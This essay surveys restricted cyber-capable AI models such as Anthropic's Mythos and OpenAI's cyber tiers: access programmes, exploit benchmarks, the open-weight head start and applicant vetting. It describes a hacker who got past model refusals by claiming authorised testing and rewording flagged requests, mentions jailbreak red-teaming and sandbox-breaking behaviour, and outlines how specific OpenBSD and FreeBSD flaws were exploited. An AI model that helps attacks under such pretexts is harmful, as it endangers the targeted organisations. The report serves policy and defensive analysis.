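# Sharing restricted AI models for cyber defence among competing firms: choosing, vetting and supervising recipients

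## What restricted cyber models are and how they came to be shared

A restricted cyber model is an AI model that its developer offers only to approved users because it can find and exploit flaws in software. It may be a version of a model with fewer safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals trained into a model and the separate classifiers that detect or block harmful requests. The provider is the company that develops the model and decides who may use it. Recipients are the organisations the provider admits, and an access programme is the set of rules by which it admits, supervises and removes them.

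The best-known programme began on 7 April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and declined to put it on general sale. Anthropic instead gave the model to about fifty organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. OpenAI runs its own programme. Many recipients compete with one another and a few compete with the provider, which creates difficulties that an ordinary software sale does not. A firm may receive a tool that could search a rival's products for weaknesses, or may learn of a flaw in shared code before its rivals do.

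### From flaw to exploit to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break a program's security. Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, explains how the flaw works.

When one computer sends data to another over the internet, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start. This hardly mattered for 27 years, because real machines report sensible numbers.

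An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a flaw. In this one, the attacker reports a range of bytes whose start is about two billion bytes from any real position. Positions are stored as 32-bit integers, which wrap around to zero after reaching their maximum. At that distance, OpenBSD's comparison gives a result with the wrong sign, so the code treats the same number as both below one limit and above another. The code deletes the only gap on its list, then tries to attach a new gap to the deleted entry. This writes to an invalid address and crashes the machine. Anyone who can connect to the machine can repeat the attack at will.

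OpenBSD published the one-line patch on 25 March 2026. The software developer Simon Willison found it in the public source code and showed it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). It adds a check that discards any report starting before the oldest byte still awaiting acknowledgement.

Before Anthropic reported it, the flaw was a zero-day, meaning the software's developers did not know about it. Known flaws usually receive a CVE number, an identifier from a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. A flaw can still be dangerous after it is published. Carlini and colleagues call the patch a roadmap to the bug, because an attacker can read the added check, work out what it prevents, and attack any machine whose owner has not yet installed the patch.

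Attackers and defenders follow the same steps until the defender writes a patch or the attacker breaks in. Security people call such a skill dual use. A flaw in the file-sharing server of the FreeBSD operating system suggests that defenders need to build exploits as well as find flaws, because a working exploit helps them decide what to fix first. The code for CVE-2026-4747 copied up to 400 bytes of an incoming message into a space with room for 96. Compilers normally insert a guard value that catches this kind of error, so someone reading the source could easily have dismissed the overflow, but here the compiler had left the guard out. The Anthropic researchers noticed this only because the model went on to build a working exploit, which gave an unauthenticated stranger full control of the server.

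Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these cyber skills. They attribute the skills to general gains in coding and reasoning, which improved both its patches and its exploits. If that is right, a provider will struggle to remove the model's ability to write exploits without also weakening its ability to write patches, but it can block requests or choose who uses the model.

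### Hosted access, weights and findings

A provider can share these abilities in three ways. It can offer hosted access, where the model runs on computers that the provider or a cloud company controls, and the recipient sends instructions and receives the model's output. It can give the recipient a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that the recipient can run the model on its own machines. Or it can keep the model to itself and share only the findings, such as a list of flaws or suggested patches.

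Glasswing participants get hosted access to the model, either through Anthropic's own interface or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three companies that are both recipients and distributors. Hosted access suits the work Anthropic had in mind, which included penetration testing (simulated attacks on one's own systems) and probing compiled programs without their source code. People have to steer that kind of work as it goes along, which they could not do with a fixed list of findings. They could do it with the model's weights, but anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, keep no records and pass the file on, and the provider cannot get it back.

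A provider that hosts a model can monitor its use, give different customers different safeguards and switch the model off. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models for 30 days for safety monitoring. After it launched Mythos 5 that month, the US government issued an export control directive against the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It later restored access for a set of US organisations, once the government had approved. Anthropic could not have cut off access in this way if recipients had held their own copies of the weights. Even a provider that hosts the model cannot recall its outputs, so a recipient that has obtained an exploit still has it after its account closes.

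Sharing only the model's findings is the most cautious arrangement, and Anthropic has moved towards it for customers it has vetted less closely. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt the model directly and try to steer it. Since August, the company's code-scanning product, Claude Security, has run on Mythos 5. Business customers point it at a repository and receive a list of findings, each with a severity rating and a proposed fix, but they cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an attack.

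Restricting a model limits access to its capabilities only until another developer publishes the weights of a comparable one. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model most capable at cyber tasks, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months. A restricted model therefore gives defenders a head start of probably less than a year.

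### Project Glasswing and its growth

Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft run large clouds, and Google also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco make devices, chips or network equipment. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell competing security products. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access so that they could scan their own and open-source code.

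The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, to help maintainers, the often unpaid people responsible for open-source projects, respond to the coming changes. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The cash equalled 4% of the maximum value of the credits, though the credits presumably cost the company less than their face value because they are for its own product.

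On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, extending it to power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not publish a list, but the trade publication SecurityWeek found that several firms had announced their own membership, including Dragos, Tenable, BT, Hitachi and Intercontinental Exchange. Anthropic said it was moving quickly because it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

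A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable went on general sale with classifiers that send risky requests to a weaker model, while Glasswing members got Mythos, with the cyber safeguards lifted, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since mainly restricted access to the model without its safeguards, rather than to the model itself. Mythos 5.1 followed, and on 6 October the company opened an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three access tiers. It is moving the Glasswing members into this program. The current model, Mythos 5.2, dates from November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it costs from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price.

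### What the models can do

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and the evidence for a leap is much better for the second.

Carlini and colleagues had models try to turn already-patched flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In another internal test, the researchers ran models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got no further than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, Mythos Preview had no working exploit that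 an outsider could launch over a network, though it built several that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

These are a company's tests of its own product, and *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) notes that the Firefox exploits ran without the browser's usual defences. However, a benchmark designed outside the company gives similar results. For *ExploitBench* (2026), Lee and Brumley, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, collected 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, and left V8's defensive sandbox on. A program scores each attempt against 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of the 41 flaws, and that no other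 model reached it on any flaw in the same set-up. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, and Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts.

A larger academic test, *ExploitGym* (2026), covers 898 real flaws, with a two-hour limit for each and the main defences turned off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them (17%) and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. *ExploitGym* estimates that only 60 to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way. Counting only those would raise Mythos Preview's success rate to roughly a quarter.

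*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how AISI, a government institute, tested whole attacks on a simulated company network. Capturing the network takes 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version later finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

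Epoch AI, a research group, published the fullest review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, on 11 June 2026. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend. Some observers had called the two models equal. Epoch AI attributes this to comparisons that used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models were already near the maximum score.

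Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at discovering vulnerabilities. The serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The new model may have caused this rise, but Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The best counter-example is curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies in fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. Anthropic's figures fit this reasonably well, since human experts who checked 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89%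 of cases.

Later releases still show a gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reported in July that Claude Opus 5, a model on general sale, nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them. In September, *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* tested three coding agents, running frontier models, on 40 known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. The agents could trigger the flaws and cause crashes, but they generally failed to turn a crash into controlled access to the machine. The argument for restricting access therefore rests mainly on exploitation, since the ability to find bugs is already widely available.

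The newest figures do show that models are getting better at finding vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Carlini and colleagues had warned in April about tests of this type, because a model may remember a published flaw. Memory is a less likely explanation for the results at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1, even though each round of scanning had left fewer and subtler bugs.

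### Whose interests differ

The provider wants defenders to get ahead of attackers. It also wants to win customers, influence the industry's rules and avoid contributing to a disaster. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, though he thought the caution was justified in this case. Recipients want their own products fixed first and their source code kept private. Those that sell security tools can also build the model into those products.

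A rival without access, by contrast, cannot use these models to scan its code while its competitors' code improves, and it cannot study what attackers will soon be able to do. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that major companies and governments were clamouring for these models by May, and these disadvantages are one reason why.

Maintainers receive the resulting security reports whether or not they asked for them. By April, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, was already spending hours a day on security reports, many of them good. Finding more vulnerabilities without providing more help adds to maintainers' workload.

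Governments want their own networks and national infrastructure protected, and some want to keep the capability from adversaries. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US policy institute IAPS, urges policymakers to treat such models as a national security risk that needs urgent action. Anthropic also consults the US government on whom to admit. The public has no such role, though it runs the software. Finding a flaw doesn't help the public until someone fixes it, and the public bears most of the harm if an exploit gets out before the patch.

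## Deciding how widely to share and whom to admit first

A provider with a restricted cyber model has three broad choices. It can pick the recipients itself, as Anthropic did at the start of Project Glasswing. It can admit anyone who passes a published set of checks, as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme aims to do. Or it can sell the model to everyone and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

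### The case for each choice

The argument for a selected list is that a small number of organisations maintain the software everyone else runs. When the maker of a browser or an operating system repairs a flaw, the fix protects huge numbers of people who never touch the model. Admitting only such organisations can therefore protect many people while limiting the number of places from which access could leak. A short list also lets the provider work closely with everyone on it. Anthropic reported in June that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity and were sharing their methods with one another. In April the company had seen no safe way to go wider because, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a disruptive model.

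OpenAI objects partly to who does the choosing. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company proposed clear criteria, strong identity checks and, over time, automated decisions, so that its staff would not have to choose between legitimate defenders. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

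OpenAI also believed that attackers were already well equipped. Existing models help with much of the work of hacking, and criminals will use whatever they can get, so defenders lose time while a provider perfects its list of recipients. OpenAI's action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), rejects both unrestricted release and confinement to a few chosen organisations. It proposes "controlled acceleration", which means giving many trusted recipients access quickly and tightening vetting and monitoring as the models become more powerful or more permissive.

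Both of these approaches treat the model as a security tool, but most customers want it for something else. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. Withholding such a model from everyone because of one dangerous ability would deny customers these benefits. Anthropic instead relied on Fable's classifiers, which redirect risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It tuned them to be cautious and admitted that they would catch some harmless requests, but they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

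Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets round the safeguards whatever the request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

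The timing of the release invites some suspicion. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release a model of this class to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. On 9 June, it announced that it had built them. Its tests may have finished that week, but an outsider can learn little from the two statements about what had changed.

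A more basic weakness of safeguards is that a model cannot verify who is using it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa with limited skills who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker told the models that the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request less aggressively and carried on.

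Fable's classifiers, which came later, avoid judging intent by blocking nearly all advanced security work, whoever asks for it. This makes Fable safer to sell but much less useful to professional defenders, who get the older model's answer when the newer one would help most. General release with safeguards serves people whose main work is not security, so it cannot replace the other two options.

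### How far the two companies have converged

For six months Anthropic ran Glasswing alongside an older Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on weaker models for vetted security professionals. In October it replaced this arrangement with three tiers, all of which include a Mythos model and are open to applications, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

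The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), are close to what OpenAI wanted in April. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For the tier that covers attacking systems with permission, it publishes lists of acceptable evidence. A testing firm can offer, for example, a recent credit for discovering a CVE-listed flaw or a recognised accreditation. Anthropic aims to review these applications within two weeks, but reviews currently take longer because demand is high.

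OpenAI, meanwhile, has often chosen centrally who gets access. It first released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests, to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) then described an ordinary verified tier for most defenders and a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for those who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable.

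OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a public model with safeguards, a verified tier that anyone can apply for, and a smaller group of users with the fewest restrictions. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as moving from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. By October, this description also fitted Anthropic.

This only partly vindicates OpenAI, because Anthropic had always presented its list as temporary. In June, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had by then admitted about 200 organisations, or at most one in a thousand of that number. The companies were also sharing different models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a provider can more easily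 justify sharing a less exceptional model widely. Some of the disagreement in April was probably more about the products than about principle.

Anthropic's process still differs in important ways from the automated, objective system that OpenAI described as its goal. Anthropic warns that meeting its listed criteria does not guarantee approval, and it reviews every application for its top tier, Specialized Access, in collaboration with the US government.

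### How long the head start lasts

The best reason to restrict a model is that it gives defenders, for some months, a tool that attackers lack. If defenders use that time to find and repair flaws, attackers will find less to exploit when they get a comparable tool. How much this achieves depends on the length of the lead. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That forecast, which meant between December 2026 and June 2027, can now be checked.

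Open-weight models matter most here, because no provider can restrict who uses them. When OpenAI started its access programme in February, it expected capable open-weight models to arrive soon. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier, and found that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The security company XBOW, quoted by Aspen Digital, said GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out half a year earlier.

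AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Open models had not done so by July. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. The gap was wider at the hardest level. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of the attacker's choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

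Other announcements from the summer deserve less weight because the comparisons with Mythos came from the companies selling the products. SC Magazine UK listed a system from the Chinese firm 360 Security Technology, whose founder called it China's version of Mythos, and another from Sakana AI in Japan.

In August, Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, held back the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, on safety grounds. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay this way before. At the end of September, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Anthropic had examined GLM-5.3 and found Mythos-class hacking ability behind weak safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a motive to call the model dangerous. But the finding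 also implied that Anthropic's own restrictions were losing value, which makes it a little easier to believe.

Better evidence came in December from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the older ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but enough to show that the two are comparable. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

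Anthropic's forecast was therefore good, though the first models arrived slightly sooner than it predicted. An open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on this kind of attack about five months after the forecast, but only a few companies have reached that level so far, not the "many" in the forecast. The tests also used simulated networks with no human defenders, and they do not show whether Kimi can now exploit a well-protected browser, which its predecessor did badly at in July.

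#### What a shorter lead changes

Organisations admitted later had less time to fix their software. Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so November is a reasonable date for the end of the original head start, at least for attacks on networks. Organisations admitted in April had about seven months before then. The June group had about five, and a firm that qualified under the October programme had about one. In that time each had to scan its code, confirm the findings, write patches and get its customers to install them.

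A provider that expects its model to stay a year ahead of those anyone can download has time to admit organisations in small groups, study each one and start with those whose failure would do the most harm. If the lead is five months, an organisation that waits four months for approval has only one month left to benefit from it. Admitting the wrong applicant also does less harm when the lead is short, because a dishonest recipient gets access only a few months before it could download a similar model. A short lead therefore favours admitting many organisations at once through standard checks.

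A short lead should also change who is admitted first. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days, but a utility may have to wait for planned maintenance to update its equipment, so the browser maker can make better use of two months with the model. The utility may gain more from someone else's help in isolating its old machines, which protects them even from flaws that nobody has found.

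Uren drew a more radical conclusion in June, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle. On this view, governments should focus on making systems harder to attack and prepare for a world in which everybody has a model as good as Mythos 5. This was premature in June, since Kimi K3 was still far behind Mythos 5 a month later. It looks much more accurate for December, at least for models of that level.

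However, closed models keep regaining their lead over open ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both completed AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held even as open models have improved, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. Each new generation of closed models therefore gives defenders another few months before open models catch up. A sensible provider would restrict its newest capabilities briefly and relax the rules on older ones as open models match them.

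Anthropic has only partly done so. In October, its generally available models still blocked most cyber work. An unverified defender may now get more help with an exploit from Kimi than from Fable, and an attacker has no reason to prefer Fable.

### Selection by consequence

When places are limited, Anthropic and OpenAI give priority to organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. Anthropic said that a successful attack on the code of the partners it added in June could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners included organisations from sectors the first group had covered poorly, such as power and water, and many were companies or nonprofits whose code other organisations depend on. OpenAI's plan similarly favours firms that can protect thousands or millions of others, such as large cloud companies,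 security platforms and makers of internet-facing equipment.

The 100 million figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain the estimate in its announcement, and "affect" could mean anything from an afternoon without a website to weeks without clean water.

When deciding whom to admit first, a provider needs to consider both the harm an attack on an organisation would do and how much access would reduce the chance of that attack succeeding. The benefit of admitting the organisation is roughly the product of the two. An attack on a large technology company would do great harm, but these companies already employ skilled security teams and have other AI tools, so the new model may reduce their risk only modestly. A small hospital has more room to improve, but it may not have anyone who can operate the model, in which case giving it an account achieves nothing.

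In its action plan, OpenAI names small hospitals, school districts, water utilities and municipalities as organisations that cannot run frontier cyber models themselves. It proposes reaching them through sector organisations, large security vendors, firms that manage security for many clients, and programmes supported by CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency. For example, one security firm might run the model on the systems of fifty hospitals and give each a list of repairs. The plan sets no targets or dates for this.

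Anthropic now has rules for the same arrangement, under which an approved firm can apply to use the model on its customers' behalf if its own staff review the results and the customers never prompt the model or see its raw output. It has also started a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which sends engineers to work on site with the people who protect operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although it had uncovered many vulnerabilities.

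Intermediaries solve the staffing problem but create two risks. A firm that scans fifty hospitals holds a list of the weaknesses of all fifty, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers than any one of them. The firm may also have products to sell, and a hospital without security staff will struggle to tell whether the repairs it recommends are necessary.

#### Banks

OpenAI put the financial sector first among industries, because sophisticated attackers target it and because the stability of the wider economy depends on it.

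Fifth Third, a regional US bank, shows how Anthropic's criterion applies to an institution less famous than its launch partner JPMorganChase. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited the bank a few weeks before 10 June. The bank's finance chief, Bryan Preston, guessed that it was invited for its role in payments, though Anthropic may have had other reasons. Fifth Third helps run Direct Express, the prepaid card through which the US Treasury pays federal benefits, does processing for US Customs and handles a large volume of payroll. If those systems stopped, many people who had never chosen Fifth Third would not get paid.

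Banks are an odd fit for a programme that aims to protect as many people as possible per recipient. A bank that repairs its own payment system protects its customers and those who trade with them, while a software supplier that repairs a product used by a thousand banks protects the customers of them all. The case for admitting a bank directly is strongest where it wrote important systems itself and nobody else can fix them. Smaller banks usually buy their main systems from specialist suppliers, so a provider with few places would often do more for them by admitting the supplier.

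#### Open-source foundations and the projects they choose

Open-source developers are about the least contentious recipients a provider can admit, because a fix to a shared library benefits everyone who uses it, including competing firms. But the organisation that can sign an agreement is often a foundation, while the people who can repair the code are volunteers scattered across thousands of projects. The Linux Foundation's place in Glasswing did not by itself give those volunteers access to the model.

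Both companies have since offered help to open-source projects more directly. By April, OpenAI had provided free security scanning to over 1,000 projects. It also offers selected maintainers of critical projects usage credits and conditional access to its scanning product. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which regularly scans projects for free on request. Individual maintainers can also apply for Defense Access.

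Someone still has to decide which projects matter most. The Open Source Security Foundation, OpenSSF, publishes a criticality score for this purpose. It combines several measurable signals about a project into a number between 0 and 1:

C = (1/Σα) × Σ α·log(1+S) / log(1+max(S,T))

S is the value of a signal, such as the number of other projects that depend on this one. T is a threshold above which a higher value doesn't raise the score, and α is the signal's weight. The logarithm compresses large numbers, so going from 1,000 dependents to 2,000 adds about as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

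In a simplified example, the formula uses two signals. Dependents have a weight of 2 and a threshold of 500,000, and contributors have a weight of 1 and a threshold of 5,000. Library A has 400,000 dependents and 12 contributors, and Library B has 20,000 dependents and 900 contributors.

| Library | Dependents | Contributors | Dependents signal | Contributors signal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
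| A | 400,000 | 12 | 0.983 | 0.301 | 0.76 |
| B | 20,000 | 900 | 0.755 | 0.799 | 0.77 |

Library A scores (2 × 0.983 + 0.301) / 3 = 0.76. Library B scores slightly higher, even though twenty times as many projects depend on A, because the logarithm shrinks A's advantage in dependents and B gains more from its many contributors.

This ranking is the wrong way round for deciding where help is needed. A has about 33,000 dependents per contributor, compared with 22 for B. If A lost eleven of its twelve contributors, its score would fall from 0.76 to 0.68, moving it down the list just as it became most likely to fail. The score measures how large and busy a project is, which is a reasonable guide to importance but can miss fragility.

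A provider could avoid this problem by using only the number of dependents to decide which projects matter, then giving priority to those with the fewest active maintainers. Ranking by fragility alone would fill the list with abandoned hobby projects that nobody uses. Letting projects volunteer, as OSS Scanner does, avoids the formula but has a similar bias, because maintainers with no spare time are less likely to sign up for ongoing security reports.

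### Complaints from those left out

Although smaller banks face the same attacks as JPMorganChase with a fraction of the staff, a list that ranks firms by the consequences of an attack will always put them near the end. They still benefit when large software and cloud companies on the list repair products they also use, but this doesn't help with anything they have built or configured themselves. Since October they have had the better option of applying for Defense Access or hiring an approved firm. However, a bank that got in that month had only weeks before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

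Cryptocurrency firms have a different argument for access. A bank can often stop or reverse a fraudulent payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer usually can't be reversed. Much of the code that controls the money is also public, so an attacker with a capable model can search it for flaws without first breaking in. Few of these firms could plausibly claim that an attack on them would affect 100 million people. A provider might also answer that their losses fall mainly on investors, while a failed water system endangers everyone who relies on it. That justifies giving these firms lower priority when only a few can be admitted, but not refusing one that passes the same checks as other applicants. Anthropic's current criteria for Defense Access concern the applicant's work and security controls, and give no industry preference.

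The complaint from outside the United States is the most serious, because a foreign organisation could meet every criterion and still lose access. All eleven launch partners that Anthropic named in April were American. The June expansion reached other countries, and *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026) reported the first British company to join publicly. Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain vetted organisations in the United States until October.

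Providers reply that software crosses borders, so a repair made in California also protects a hospital in Lyon. They also say they intend to widen access. OpenAI promises to work with "trusted democratic allies and partners", and Anthropic said in June that future expansions would include organisations overseas. But foreign firms write important software too, and companies in California won't repair it for them. These firms can now turn to open-weight models instead. AISI notes that an organisation can host such a model privately, and that the developer can't change or withdraw it afterwards. A European utility that lost access to Mythos in June therefore has a practical reason to build its defences on Kimi, whatever it thinks of relying on a Chinese company.

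## Checking who applicants are and what they intend

Vetting means checking who an applicant is, what it will use the model for and whether it can keep its access secure. Providers need it because, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out, a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" can come from a defender or an attacker.

OpenAI has since renamed its programme Daybreak. Daybreak's Blue tier is for defensive work and its Red tier is for attacking systems with permission. Anthropic's nearest equivalents are Defense Access and Red Team Access, and it also has Specialized Access for testing the most critical infrastructure. Both companies check applicants in similar ways.

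### Legal identity

Anthropic and OpenAI both use an outside firm, Persona, to check identities. Anthropic asks the person applying to provide a physical government photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital driving licences. A company must also give its legal name, address and registration number. At OpenAI, a company fills in a form, and Persona then emails it a request to complete a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI then does its own review of the company's eligibility and suitability, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

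Passing these checks shows that the applicant resembles the photo on a plausible document and that a company with that number exists, but not that the person works for the company. Anthropic therefore tells organisations to apply from an account with their own email domain, which an outsider would find harder to obtain. A determined impostor can still use a stolen passport and a doctored video, or buy a dormant company with years of clean filings. The result of a check can also become out of date, because a company keeps its registration number when someone buys it.

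Honest applicants can also fail verification. *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI's guide to its general business check, lists blurred or cropped documents and details that don't match official records as reasons for failure. In *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that an employee had started the general check and the firm's authorised representative had then scanned their own ID. The customer said the system rejected the mismatch, then turned away every account owner who tried again.

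### Ownership

A real company can still belong to someone the provider would reject. Banks have long had this problem with money launderers. Under a 2016 rule from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, a bank must identify each person who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, directly or through other companies. It must also identify one person who controls the customer, such as the chief executive. The bank collects each person's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number or equivalent (Troutman, 2026).

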